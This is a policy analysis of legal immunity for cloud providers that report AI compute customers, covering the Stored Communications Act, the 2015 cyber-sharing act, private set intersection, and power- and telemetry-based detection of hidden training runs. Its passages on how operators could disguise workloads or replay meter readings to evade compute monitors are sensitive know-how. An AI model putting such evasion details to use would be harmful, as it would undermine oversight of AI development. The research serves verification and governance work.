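The Second Circuit, in New York, rejected a good-faith requirement for immunity in 1999, noting that Congress had removed one from an earlier draft of the law. The First Circuit, in Boston, agreed in 2003. In 2019 it granted immunity to the brokerage Fidelity, even though the plaintiffs alleged that Fidelity had maliciously filed a false report about them to draw attention away from itself.

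The New York and Boston courts have the better reading of the statute, but extending their rule of unconditional immunity to AI cloud providers would be risky. Google, Microsoft and Amazon rent chips to AI developers and also build their own models. Under that rule, a provider could file a false report about a customer that competes with it and not be liable. The customer might never learn of the report, let alone prove the motive.

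### Immunity for past cooperation

In January 2006, AT&T customers filed Hepting v. AT&T, alleging that the company had let the National Security Agency copy their internet traffic without warrants. A retired AT&T technician supplied documents describing the equipment allegedly used. That July, the judge refused to dismiss the case, writing that no reasonable company in AT&T's position could have believed the alleged dragnet was legal.

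Congress ended the suit with the FISA Amendments Act of July 2008. The act required courts to dismiss suits against companies that had helped intelligence agencies if the attorney general certified that one of several conditions applied. For the programme at issue in Hepting, it was enough that the company had received a written request stating that the president had authorised the activity and that it was lawful. The company did not have to show that it had believed these statements. A judge could reject the certification only if substantial evidence did not support it, and could examine that evidence in secret.

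The judge dismissed Hepting and dozens of similar suits in June 2009. An appeals court upheld the immunity in 2011, noting that customers could still sue the government. But the main suit against the government, Jewel v. NSA, failed after years of argument about state secrets. If a law blocks suits against providers, the right to sue the government may therefore give customers very little recourse in practice.

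The 2008 law also protects later cooperation under court orders and Section 702 directives. This cooperation is much easier to defend, because a court has approved either the order or the procedures behind the directive.

### The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015

Congress passed the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 to encourage companies to tell each other and the government about cyberattacks. The Act, codified in Title 6 of the U.S. Code, lets a company share a "cyber threat indicator" for a cybersecurity purpose "notwithstanding any other provision of law". That phrase overrides the Stored Communications Act, so the 2015 Act permits companies to share this information as well as protecting them from liability for doing so.

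A cyber threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" an item listed in the U.S. Code, such as probing a system for weaknesses, a way of defeating its security, a method of tricking a legitimate user, remote control of hijacked machines, or the harm an incident causes. The Department of Homeland Security and Department of Justice's *Guidance to Assist Non-Federal Entities to Share Cyber Threat Indicators* (2024) gives examples such as malware found on a manufacturer's network and the IP addresses flooding a newspaper's website with traffic. Background information can qualify if someone needs it to understand the attack. The departments say that the entire contents of a hacked computer's hard drive, or network logs shared in bulk, probably would not qualify.

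Before sharing an indicator, a company must remove anything it knows to be personal information about a specific individual, unless that information is directly related to the threat. It can do this by hand or with software. For example, a company sharing a fraudulent email would normally keep the sender's address and remove the recipients' names. If attackers have taken over an employee's email account, the company can keep that address because other companies may need it to recognise the attack. The duty covers only information about individuals, so a provider wouldn't have to remove a corporate customer's name.

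A company gets full immunity only if it shares information through certain channels. It can send indicators to the Department of Homeland Security through an automated system, a web form or email. The immunity also covers follow-up discussions about an indicator already shared and communications with the company's own federal regulator about a threat. If a company first shares an indicator by sending it directly to the FBI, the sharing is still permitted, but the company is not immune from lawsuits over it.

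DHS automatically passes indicators to other agencies. The U.S. Code names seven departments and offices as recipients, including Commerce, Defense and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence. It allows agencies to use the information only for cybersecurity, responding to specific threats of death, serious injury or serious economic harm, protecting children from serious threats, and investigating or prosecuting certain crimes, such as hacking, identity theft, espionage and theft of trade secrets. Export violations are not on the list, so Commerce could receive an indicator about a cloud customer but be unable to use it solely to enforce a chip licence. Agencies also can't use indicators to regulate a company's lawful activities.

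Sharing information under the Act is voluntary. Under the U.S. Code, nothing in the Act lets an agency require a company to provide information, or make a federal contract depend on the company sharing indicators. An agency therefore could not use the Act to require standing reports on AI customers.

The Act's protection for providers is ambiguous in two ways. The bar on suits in the U.S. Code protects sharing "conducted in accordance with" the Act and has no exception for honest mistakes. A provider that sincerely but wrongly identified something as an indicator might lose the immunity, though it could still use the SCA's good-faith defence because the Act preserves other defences. The Act also says that it does not supersede contracts or terms of service. A customer whose contract promised confidentiality could cite that sentence, the provider could answer that the Act bars any suit over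 the sharing, and the wording does not settle who would win.

### Testing a customer's identity and a training run

Suppose a provider discovers that a rented server is controlling hijacked computers in a hospital. The server's IP address and traffic pattern clearly qualify as indicators. An email address the attacker has used elsewhere might also qualify, if other companies could use it to detect the attack. Sharing the customer's legal name and card number is harder to justify because, although an investigator would want them, the hospital doesn't need them to block the traffic.

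The list of indicators ends with a catch-all for any other attribute of a threat, but only if disclosing it is "not otherwise prohibited by law". The SCA bans providers from giving customer records to an agency, so the catch-all doesn't cover a customer's name unless an exception applies, such as the one for emergencies. If none does, the provider can share the technical indicators and wait for a subpoena for the name.

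An unexplained training run almost certainly does not qualify as a cybersecurity threat, which is an action on or through an information system that may result in an "unauthorized effort" to harm the security, availability, confidentiality or integrity of a system or its data. A company in Singapore that rents a thousand chips has permission to use them, even if it uses all of them for three months and won't say why. The departments' guidance says that heavy use of bandwidth is not a threat when the user has authorisation, even if it incidentally causes problems, and heavy use of chips seems similar.

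A provider could cite the words "may result in" to argue that the customer might be training a model to carry out cyberattacks. Under that reading, almost any large training run would count as a threat, because a capable general model can help with hacking. The argument would be plausible if the provider had evidence that the customer was building an attack tool and choosing targets, but chip-hours and power readings would not show that.

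Hidden ownership doesn't qualify either. A customer that conceals a Chinese parent may break export rules or the provider's terms, but concealment alone is not an attack on a computer system. Training a model through a stolen account would qualify, because the access itself is unauthorised. The provider could then share the log-in addresses and the method of entry, but not a list of everyone who had rented a similar number of chips.

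The Act wouldn't help providers find a training run split between several clouds. It exempts the exchange of indicators from antitrust law but does not permit competitors to exchange customer lists. Providers would need separate legal permission to compare them.

### Lapses and renewal

Congress enacted the Act for ten years, and it expired on 30 September 2025 during a government shutdown. According to DWT's *Congress Extends CISA 2015 Through September 2026* (2026), Congress revived it on 12 November, let it lapse again for several days after 30 January 2026, then extended it on 3 February through the end of September.

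The Act still protects sharing that occurred before a lapse. According to Brown's *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September But Then What*, the February renewal also applied retroactively from the first lapse. But a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send an indicator could not know that Congress would later protect sharing during the lapse.

A stopgap funding law extended the Act again, until 11 December. The law dates from 2 September 2026, according to Legal 500's *Lawmakers Preserve IRS Funding Ahead Of December Deadline* (2026). Federal News Network reports that Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the committee responsible, has held up a long-term renewal because he wants it to address concerns about free speech.

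The House has passed a ten-year renewal as section 1706 of its annual defence bill. According to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*, this would keep the Act in force through 2035, add a definition of AI and update the sharing procedures. Thirty-five business associations urged congressional leaders on 1 November to keep the renewal in the final bill. The Senate had failed in July to open debate on its own version, in a 50 to 46 vote that needed 60 to pass.

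On 5 December 2026 the Act was still in force but had only six days left before it expired. Two days earlier the Senate majority leader, John Thune, had taken the first procedural step towards the funding package that may carry the defence bill. Richman (2026) reported in *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* that Thune said the text might appear over the weekend. Nobody outside the negotiations yet knew whether the text would contain the ten-year renewal, another short extension or neither.

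### Cooperation and resistance

Supporters of immunity argue that companies won't share information if each disclosure could lead to a lawsuit. In a July letter quoted by Federal News Network, industry associations wrote that Gold Eagle, a Treasury clearinghouse for finding and fixing software flaws, depends on the 2015 Act's protections. The Senate Intelligence Committee warned in 2007 that companies facing suits like Hepting might refuse even lawful requests in future.

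A company gains little from voluntarily sharing a warning, so even a small legal risk can outweigh the benefit. However, most people who make this argument represent companies that would receive the immunity. Immunity also may not be enough to sustain sharing. The DHS inspector general found in 2024 that the number of indicators shared through the department's automated system fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, even though the legal protection stayed the same. This is imperfect evidence, because the fall was partly due to a federal agency that stopped contributing, but immunity evidently didn't prevent the decline.

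Immunity from lawsuits gives a provider one less reason to pay lawyers to fight an unlawful government request. If the request is secret, the provider may be the only party able to object, so the request could go unchallenged.

Qwest, a telephone company, seems to have resisted partly for legal reasons. A lawyer for Joseph Nacchio, its former chief executive, said in 2006 that Nacchio had refused to give the National Security Agency customers' call records because the agency offered no legal process and disclosure would break privacy law. But Yahoo fought surveillance directives in 2007 and 2008 even though the law already protected companies that complied. Its challenge failed, but it shows that companies can have reasons to resist besides fear of lawsuits, and a cloud provider with foreign customers has an obvious commercial reason to do so.

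Liability is also a weak deterrent when disclosures stay secret. Without the technician's documents, AT&T's customers might never have had enough evidence to sue. So lawmakers can't rely on damages alone to make providers protect customers.

Whether providers should have immunity probably depends on how the government asks. Immunity for obeying a written order does customers little harm if a judge has approved the order or the provider had a fair chance to challenge it. Immunity for obeying an informal request is much more dangerous, because the provider can then simply comply with an official's telephone call without legal risk. The court in Lopez was right that a bank should have to justify handing over records on verbal instructions. A provider that remains liable for complying with informal requests has good reason to ask for a subpoena.

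### A clause for compute reports

None of these laws would work for AI reports without changes. The SCA protects responses to legal process, the bank immunity applies only to financial institutions, and the 2015 Act excludes most of the information that officials want. Congress would need a new clause, and permission would have to come first, since immunity alone would leave the disclosure unlawful. Its opening could read:

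> Notwithstanding section 2702 of title 18, a provider shall report to the designated agency the listed facts about any customer whose use exceeds the threshold. No person may sue the provider for making that report, unless the provider knew it was false or had no reasonable basis for it.

The listed facts would include the customer's name, ultimate parent company, number of chips and dates of use. The clause should explicitly exclude customer content, so that a provider gets no protection for sending model weights along with the report. Optional reports need narrower terms, because a provider that chooses whom to report has more opportunity to harm a competitor. For optional reports, the clause could require the provider to record the specific facts behind its suspicion.

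The "reasonable basis" test would protect honest errors. For example, a provider should be immune if it wrongly reports that its Singapore customer belongs to a firm in Shenzhen because it relied on a six-month-old registry entry. Immunity should not cover a provider that invents a Chinese parent company to embarrass a rival. Judges should be able to dismiss weak suits early, before a small provider's legal fees exceed what it earned from the customer. A customer with real evidence of malice should still get a hearing, with the report under seal if necessary.

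The clause should explicitly bar contract claims, including those brought in arbitration. The bank immunity does this, but the 2015 Act does not do so clearly. The clause should also specify whether it covers a provider's decision to cut off a customer. The bank immunity protects the report but does not expressly protect a bank that closes an account. Excluding cutoff decisions from the clause would give providers a reason to check their facts before shutting down a customer's cluster.

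Congress would also have to protect providers that reasonably decide not to report. Otherwise, they would file reports just to protect themselves, as banks do. If a provider asked sensible questions, wrote down the answers and concluded that a customer was below the threshold, the agency shouldn't be able to fine it just because that conclusion was wrong.

In return, the law could require the provider to use a secure government portal, keep a record of what it sent and correct errors within a fixed time. The law should avoid the 2015 Act's repeated expirations. If Congress wants to review the law after ten years, it can let the reporting duty expire then but keep the immunity for reports already filed. The Defense Production Act already keeps its immunity in force even if its main powers expire.

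### Losses that US immunity cannot prevent

A US statute can stop an American court from hearing a customer's claim against a provider for sharing information, but a court in Norway or Singapore does not have to apply it. A foreign regulator could fine the provider for the same disclosure, and a foreign customer could try to collect a judgment from the provider's local data centre. If the contract specifies English law and London arbitration, the US statute might not help the provider much in that arbitration.

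Immunity also would not entitle a cloud provider to reimbursement for settling with a customer, unless Congress had separately agreed to pay. Manufacturers of Agent Orange, a herbicide used in the Vietnam War, settled lawsuits by veterans and then asked the US government to reimburse them, relying partly on the Defense Production Act's protection. In Hercules v. United States (1996), the Supreme Court rejected their claim, holding that the Act gives companies a defence against liability but does not require the government to cover their losses.

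Legal immunity does not stop customers from leaving. A foreign developer can take its next training run elsewhere without proving that the provider did anything wrong, and it is most likely to leave over reports that reveal its plans or expose its files. Providers therefore have a commercial reason to share no more than the law requires, even when they are immune for sharing more.

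## Technical methods that reveal less customer data

The minimum a provider must share depends on what officials want to know. They can learn whether a company is a customer without seeing the whole customer list, or how much computing a customer used without seeing its files. Some technical methods let officials get such answers while the underlying data stays with the provider or the customer. These methods reduce the intrusion more than the legal risk, because even a one-word answer reveals information about the customer.

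### Is this customer on a list?

If export-control officials send cloud providers a list of suspect companies, as FinCEN sends names to banks under section 314(a), every provider learns which companies are under suspicion. *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence* (2024) warns that an employee may tip off a suspect, and that a company learns of suspicions about people who are not its customers. If the providers send their customer lists to the officials instead, the officials receive thousands of names they have no use for.

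Private set intersection lets two parties find the entries their lists share without showing each other the rest. *Private Information Retrieval and Its Applications* (2023) gives the example of an airline's passenger list and a security agency's list of terrorism suspects. One version hides the officials' list inside a polynomial. Suppose every company has a registration number, the officials suspect companies 3 and 7, and the provider's customers are companies 5 and 7.

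1. The officials write a polynomial that equals zero only at the numbers on their list: P(x) = (x − 3)(x − 7) = x² − 10x + 21.
2. They encrypt the coefficients 1, −10 and 21 and send them to the provider. The encryption lets the provider do arithmetic with these numbers without being able to read them.
3. For each customer number y, the provider picks a random number r and calculates r × P(y) + y, which stays encrypted. For customer 7, P(7) is zero, so the result is 7 whatever r is. For customer 5, P(5) is −4, so if r is 9 the result is −31.
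4. The provider shuffles the results and returns them. The officials decrypt them and find 7, which is on their list, and −31, which is not.

Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so a non-match looks random. The provider does not learn which customer matched. The officials learn how many customers the provider checked, and the provider can infer the length of the officials' list from the number of coefficients. Both sides can pad their lists with dummy entries to hide the exact lengths.

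Neither side has to show the other its list, but each has to trust that the other's input is honest. If the officials sent an encrypted zero for every coefficient, P(y) would be zero for every customer and the provider would return its entire customer list. The provider can prevent this by fixing the first coefficient at 1. It can't stop the officials from listing companies they have no reason to suspect, so a judge or inspector would have to approve the list. The officials would not notice if the provider left out a valuable customer.

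Exchanging hashed names is simpler but protects the names much less. A hash is a fixed-length code that software calculates from a piece of text, and the same name always gives the same code. Running the calculation backwards is impractical, but company names can be guessed because they are in public registers. A provider that received the officials' hashes could hash every company name in the Singapore register and look for the same codes. An ordinary computer can hash millions of names in seconds. Adding a secret word to each name before hashing would keep outsiders from guessing, but both sides need that word to produce matching codes, so each could still guess the other's names.

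Officials using private set intersection can also guess by putting speculative names on their list, but the provider can limit the list's length and how often they run the search.

The reliability of a match depends on the quality of the records being compared. An exact comparison treats "Yunda Technology" and "Yunda Technology Co Ltd" as different companies. *Privacy-preserving Fuzzy Name Matching for Sharing Financial Intelligence* (2024) proposes a way to compare similar names in encrypted form, which would catch variant spellings but probably also produce some false matches. Neither method would find a customer hidden behind a reseller.

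According to *Privacy Technologies for Financial Intelligence*, the European Union's financial intelligence units have compared lists of suspects for more than a decade using a privacy-preserving system called Ma3tch. A large cloud provider could run such a comparison on its existing computers.

The SCA is a bigger obstacle than the technology. The Justice Department's *Requests for Information Under the Electronic Communications Privacy Act* (2008), the same opinion that limited national security letters, concludes that the SCA's ban on giving customer records to the government covers even confirming that a named person is a customer, whether or not the relationship is already public. The opinion treats confirming that an unnamed subscriber has a particular telephone number as a much closer question, but concludes that the ban covers this too. Replacing names with registration numbers therefore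 probably doesn't avoid the ban.

A provider can apparently say that someone is not a customer. But if it answers "no" about one company and "no comment" about the next, officials can infer that the second company is a customer.

In the polynomial scheme, the provider doesn't know whether it has revealed anyone, so it could argue that it did not "knowingly" disclose a record. This defence is weak, since both sides run the search to reveal matches. A subpoena might authorise the disclosure, but a provider would struggle to contest one if it can't read the names in it. Congress would do better to authorise the matching expressly and have a judge review each list of names.

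Officials could ask for only the number of matches between their list and the provider's customer list. Du, Ji and colleagues (2022) warn in *DP-PSI* that the result can still identify someone. For example, if the officials' list contains only one company, a count of one confirms that the company is a customer. The researchers propose adding random noise, which suits statistics better than a search for a particular suspect.

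### How much computing did the customer use, and for what?

To estimate how much computing a customer did, a provider multiplies the number of chips by their peak speed, their utilisation and the time in use. Suppose the Singapore company's thousand chips are A100s, an older Nvidia model, and it rents them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds). Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, give the A100's peak speed as 312 trillion operations per second with 16-bit numbers. At the 34% utilisation that Heim and colleagues assumed:

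1,000 × 3.12 × 10¹⁴ × 0.34 × 7.78 × 10⁶ ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ operations

Only the utilisation is a guess, and the provider can instead assume the maximum, with the chips running at full speed throughout and using 8-bit numbers, which an A100 processes twice as fast as 16-bit numbers. The total is then about 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations, less than half the 10²⁵ that trigger notification under the EU's AI Act, so the provider can rule this customer out using only its bill.

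For customers whose upper limit is above the threshold, Heim and colleagues suggest measuring what the machines did. Counters inside each chip record how many instructions it carried out. The network's layout shows whether two machines could have worked on the same job, and the traffic between them suggests whether they did. Heavy traffic into and out of the cluster can show that machines elsewhere took part. Heim and colleagues also recommend estimating the rate of computing as well as the total, to catch customers who split a training run between providers.

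Power consumption is a poor measure of how much computing was done. The energy an operation takes depends on factors such as the number format and the values being multiplied, so different amounts of computing can produce the same reading. From measurements on A100s, Kimpson and colleagues calculated that, in the worst case, power readings could not rule out hidden work equal to 116% of what the machine could do in its declared format. The figure can exceed 100% because hidden work might use a faster format. They found that an operator could actually hide at least 41%. With extra checks, including re-running the declared work, the worst case fell to 5.9%. A provider can already set an upper limit on the amount of computing from its billing records, without a power meter.

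Power use is more helpful for distinguishing training from serving, the work of answering users' queries. Training repeats a cycle of calculating, exchanging results and updating the model, while the work of serving changes constantly as requests come and go. Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to show steady use of the chips, regular communication between them and little contact with the internet. Earlier classifiers had reached about 95% accuracy on related tasks, but Heim and colleagues thought even a 5% error rate might be too high if each mistake meant reporting an innocent customer.

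Experiments in 2026 did better, at least when workloads were not disguised. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, took readings once a second from nine counters built into Nvidia chips, which measure things such as power, temperature and memory use. Over 1,404 runs on nine chip models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the other work as training. Its accuracy fell to 43–87% on the hardest disguised workloads of kinds it had not seen before.

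The provider's own counters are good enough when only the customer is suspected, because customers normally can't tamper with the provider's monitoring. A provider that wanted to deceive a regulator, however, could replay old readings. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) therefore clamped a current probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200. They made 930 five-second recordings of 17 language models and 25 other workloads. Their software separated training, inference (running a trained model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even on models it had not been trained on. But they tested only one chip, and some ways of disguising a workload made it considerably harder to detect.

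In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) recorded a GPU's supply current during work the customer was allowed to do and flagged anything that looked different, rather than teaching software to recognise training. In 23.4 hours of recordings from one H200, this method caught at least 99.9% of the five-second windows that contained prohibited training. As a continuous monitor, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours.

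At that rate, a thousand chips would produce more than a hundred false alarms an hour, unless the monitor waited for alarms from many chips at once. Waiting would be reasonable for detecting a large training run, which uses many chips simultaneously. The method also needs a complete, unfalsified recording of the permitted work to compare against. The test used a very small model.

A regulator could also use a single meter to measure the whole building's power use. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated a data centre and detected at least 96% of training runs from five minutes of readings, with a 1% false-alarm rate, as long as the operator wasn't hiding them. In small-scale tests, the disguise that worked best against their detector required 93% to 267% more computing to train an equally good model. Other equipment with a similar cycle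 also set the detector off, and nobody has tried it on a real data centre. The size of the electricity bill alone is much less informative. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) puts the demand of 1,000 H100s at about one megawatt, which is not enough to identify a building as an AI site.

Saleh K. (2026), in *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance*, looked for signals that remain available even when a verifier can trust neither the chip nor the computer controlling it. The timing of test calculations can show that a chip is busy, but this falls far short of showing what a particular customer is doing.

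Some of these measurements can reveal content. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work in which researchers used physical signals of this kind to recover a model's design and weights, and even users' text. A rule could reduce this risk by limiting how often the meter takes a reading. Gargiulo and Kulp took ten million readings a second, but their accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one in 256. The whole-building method needs only two readings a second. A regulator that wants to know whether a customer is training a model has no good reason to collect data detailed enough to reconstruct the model.

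These methods disclose nothing while the results stay with the provider. If the provider tells an agency that a named customer is probably training a model, it discloses information about that customer, even though the claim is an inference and may be wrong. The agency would probably need a court order to obtain that information, as it would for chip-hours. A reading for a whole building that many customers share is less likely to count as a customer record, but if one developer leases the entire building, the reading describes that developer.

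### Is the customer's declaration true?

Heim and colleagues suggest asking large customers what they are doing, comparing their answers with the measurements, and following up where the two disagree. Cryptography can make these answers easier to check.

The simplest form is a signed usage record. The provider's software uses a secret key to add a digital signature to a record of the customer's chips and hours. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed the record and that nobody has changed it since. This would be useful under the November 2026 export rule, where a data centre's figures may pass through a server maker before they reach BIS. However, the signature will still be valid if the provider's meter is wrong or the provider lies.

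Attestation replaces some of the trust in the provider with trust in the chip. When a secure processor starts, its hardware hashes the software it has loaded and signs the hash with a key stored in the chip. Anyone who knows the hash of the approved software can then check whether the machine loaded it. The identity of the approved software is not secret, so it does not matter if someone guesses it from the hash.

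*Part II* of Petrie and Aarne's (2025) series on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees describes how to extend this to a whole training run. Keys in the main processor and the AI chip sign a record of the starting software, and a temporary key signs the code and data that the machine loads later. An auditor with the full logs can check that the run matched the developer's description, but also sees much of what the developer wants to keep secret.

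An automated check avoids that. A program inside the protected hardware examines the records and issues a signed certificate stating only that the job passed. Unlike compelled decryption, this gives nobody else a key to the customer's files. Petrie and Aarne suggest that the developer could work through approved tools that block forbidden jobs, or that the program could scan the code and usage data for signs of such jobs or test a single claim by the developer. Testing one claim seems the most practical for now, as long as the claim is about something measurable. A program can check that a run used fewer than 10²⁵ operations much more easily than it can check that the model is harmless.

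Attestation covers only the machines that take part in it, so a developer could produce a valid certificate for one job and run another elsewhere. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes accounting for enough of the chips' total time that too little remains for a violation. The Singapore company's thousand chips provide 2.16 million chip-hours in 90 days. If verified records account for 2.1 million of them, the other 60,000 could have performed at most about 7 × 10²² operations at 16-bit peak speed, far too few for a reportable training run. Cloud providers are well placed to make this calculation because they already know the total chip-hours, though only for their own chips.

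An auditor can test the records by re-running a sample of the work. Jin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Trusting What You Cannot See*, built a system that lets customers check whether a cloud company has trained a model as promised. During training, the company sends the customer hashes of intermediate results, so it can't alter them later. The customer then picks pieces of the run at random, and secure hardware on the company's side repeats them without revealing the model. If 5% of the pieces are false and the customer checks 60, the chance of finding at least one is:

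1 − 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 95%

A provider or regulator could use the same approach to check a customer, but it would still miss work that the customer never declared. Zero-knowledge proofs, which prove a calculation correct without revealing its inputs, would need no sampling or secure hardware. But Jin and colleagues cite a system that added as much as 15 minutes to the time a medium-sized language model took to produce a single token, roughly a word.

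These methods are at very different stages:

| Method | When it could be ready | Who must be trusted | What still leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed usage records | Now | The provider and its meter | Whatever is in the record, such as name, chips and hours |
| Attestation, with an auditor reading the logs | Now for small jobs | The chip makers and the auditor | Code and data, to the auditor |
| Attestation, with an automated check | After more software development | The chip makers and whoever wrote the check | Pass or fail, and who asked for the check |
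| Security processor added to existing chips | Under two years of design and testing for one version, on a 2024 estimate | Its maker, and inspectors who look for tampering | Pass or fail |
| Security processor built into new chips | About four to eight years | The chip maker and independent auditors | Pass or fail |

According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's confidential computing for AI chips was an early release in April 2025 and worked only within a single machine, while large training runs use thousands. Nvidia did not claim that the technology could withstand sophisticated physical tampering. This weakness matters much more if the data centre's owner is helping to hide the work than if only the customer is suspected, because people who rent chips over the internet have no physical access to them. Petrie and Aarne think this limited security may be enough for domestic regulation but not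 for agreements between rival states.

One proposal for stronger protection is a separate security processor in a tamper-resistant enclosure. A data centre could plug it into an expansion slot or fit it in place of the existing network card, where it could monitor data moving between machines. Building it into new chips would be more secure but take longer. Redesigning the leading chips might take one to four years, and older chips would stay useful for advanced AI for 2.7 to 3.9 years after the new ones appeared.

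Scher and Thiergart warned that most verification methods needed years of research, and suggested that physical inspections could often replace them. An inspector can already count the chips in a data centre, but will probably see more of the operator's business than a certificate would reveal.

Under the SCA, it matters who sends the certificate, because a provider that tells an agency "this customer passed" discloses information about the customer, just as it would by confirming a match. The customer can send the certificate directly, or the provider can send it with the customer's consent. Consent to release a single "yes" is narrow enough for the customer to understand.

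A missing certificate is harder to handle, because reporting it would also disclose a customer record. The law could instead require providers to refuse large clusters to customers without a valid certificate, and to declare regularly that every large customer has one. The declaration would not identify any customers, and the provider could keep it true by cutting off any customer whose certificate had expired.

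## Limits on how agencies use and keep the data

A certificate showing only that a customer passed a check gives an agency little to misuse. Most other ways of collecting information give the agency the customer's name, owner and number of chips. The harm to the customer then depends on who else sees the record, what they use it for and how long the agency keeps it.

### The main controls

A purpose limit lists what an agency may use the data for, as the 2015 information-sharing act does for signs of cyberattacks. The list has to be narrow to restrict much. An agency could cite "national security" for almost any interest in an AI company, but an official limited to "enforcing chip export licences" could not use the same record in a tax audit.

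A milder limit than a bar on sharing is masking, which lets intelligence agencies share a record while hiding the names in it. When a National Security Agency (NSA) report mentions an American, the agency usually replaces the name with a phrase such as "a named U.S. company", and other agencies must show why they need the name before NSA reveals it. NSA revealed 24,487 identities in 2025, according to the *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from ODNI, the office that coordinates US intelligence agencies. That was almost twice the 2024 figure, because of a single report on foreign hackers. BIS could similarly tell the Defense Department about "a company in Singapore" and withhold the name until someone needed it.

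Deletion dates limit how much an agency holds at once. An agency that receives 500 reports a month will hold 6,000 if it deletes them after a year, or 60,000 if it waits ten years. Deletion also protects customers when every other control fails, since nobody can leak or steal a record that no longer exists. This protection requires every agency with a copy to delete it by the same date.

Approval rules require officials to get someone else's agreement before searching for a named customer. Audit logs record who searched, which customer they searched for, and why, so an inspector can find improper searches later. Logs cost little to keep, but they help only if someone reads them and every way of searching the data creates an entry.

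Notifying customers lets them correct mistakes, such as a report that names the wrong parent company. Investigators dislike notice because it warns suspects, though an agency could delay it until an inquiry ends. Foreign intelligence law generally requires prosecutors to notify people only when they plan to use the collected material against them. ODNI counted six criminal proceedings in 2025 in which prosecutors gave such notice.

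Public statistics show outsiders whether use of the data is growing. Agencies need to take some care when publishing them, because there are so few large AI customers. For example, a table showing one reportable customer in Norway would identify that customer to anyone in the industry.

### FBI searches about Americans

Section 702 offers the best evidence on whether these controls work. Agencies may target only foreigners abroad, but they also collect what Americans write to those foreigners. The FBI receives the messages collected for about 3% of targets and can search them for a particular American without a warrant. "American" here includes companies, so a search for a US cloud reseller or AI developer is treated as a search for an American.

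The official figures cover years that run from December to November:

| Year | FBI search terms about Americans | Main rule changes during the year |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 119,383 | More approvals and training, following changes to the search system in 2021 |
| 2023 | 57,094 | Written reason required before each search; penalties for repeated careless searches |
| 2024 | 5,518 | Approval required before each search; Justice Department audits all of them; most searches purely for evidence of crime banned |
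| 2025 | 7,413 | None as large |

The FBI counts each term once, however often its staff use it. One person may account for ten terms, such as a name, a passport number and several email addresses. If any term in a batch of 50 relates to an American, the FBI counts all 50.

An earlier change only altered a default setting. Until the summer of 2021, FBI staff searching several databases at once had to opt out of Section 702 data, and many searched it by accident. The FBI then made them opt in instead. Recorded searches fell from 3,171,012 in the first half of that year to 223,041 in the second, according to the *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026) by the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog. The board cautions that nearly all the searches in the first half came from a few huge batches, which one user ran to find victims of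 Russian hacking. The effect of the new default is therefore unclear, but excluding sensitive data by default takes almost no effort.

It is also hard to tell which later rule reduced searches the most. The 90% fall in searches between 2023 and 2024 followed the written-reason rule and overlapped with the April 2024 law that required approvals. Fewer searches also don't always mean more privacy. Justice Department officials told PCLOB that long forms, frequent audits and fear of discipline may be discouraging proper searches. They also had anecdotal evidence that some staff were reading through the data by hand, which could expose more people's messages than a search for one name.

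The violations were serious before these reforms. *A Review of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Querying Practices* (2025), by the Justice Department's inspector general, traces a rise in improper searches from about 2016. In 2018 the surveillance court found that the FBI's search procedures, as its staff applied them, violated the statute and the Fourth Amendment. According to Locke Step's *The Writ Rides the Defense Bill*, a court opinion of April 2022 counted more than 278,000 improper searches. They included searches for people arrested at the George Floyd protests, suspects in the January 2021 Capitol attack and 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign.

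In the year after the 2024 law, 98.66% of the FBI's recorded searches about Americans followed the rules. Most of the failures were administrative mistakes such as typing errors. The inspector general relied on the department's own auditors for these judgements and would not conclude that the problems were "entirely in the past".

When the surveillance court approved the March 2026 Section 702 certification, it objected to filters that let analysts narrow a set of results to one American's messages without the approvals and records the law requires, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Accused of Concealing Secret Court Ruling on Warrantless Surveillance*. The Justice Department appealed. The Volokh Conspiracy's *A new report on section 702 of FISA* (2026), a law blog's defence of the programme, says officials now treat use of the FBI's filter as a search and record it. But the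 Brennan Center argues that the 2025 search counts are incomplete, citing press reports that the FBI went on using a second, similar tool after the department shut down the first, and that the NSA and the CIA had their own.

The Brennan Center seems right, although nobody outside the government can tell how many searches are missing. The compliance rate has the same weakness, because auditors checked only recorded searches. The government has still not published the ruling, and EPIC, a privacy group, sued on 24 November for its release.

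### The dispute over a warrant

Intelligence officials argue that they collected the messages lawfully and should not need a judge's permission to look at them. They also point to the programme's value. PCLOB found that 63% of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing in 2025 contained Section 702 information reported by NSA, and that searches about Americans had helped to stop threats to lives and infrastructure. The 63% figure supports collecting foreigners' messages, which few reformers oppose, but does little to justify searches about Americans. The finding about those searches is more relevant, but the public version of the report gives few details.

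Officials would also struggle to show probable cause for a warrant early in an inquiry, or when the American is a victim. The FBI estimated that 786 of the search terms it used in 2025 were mainly meant to protect the person searched for, and that 3,934 were about someone it was already investigating.

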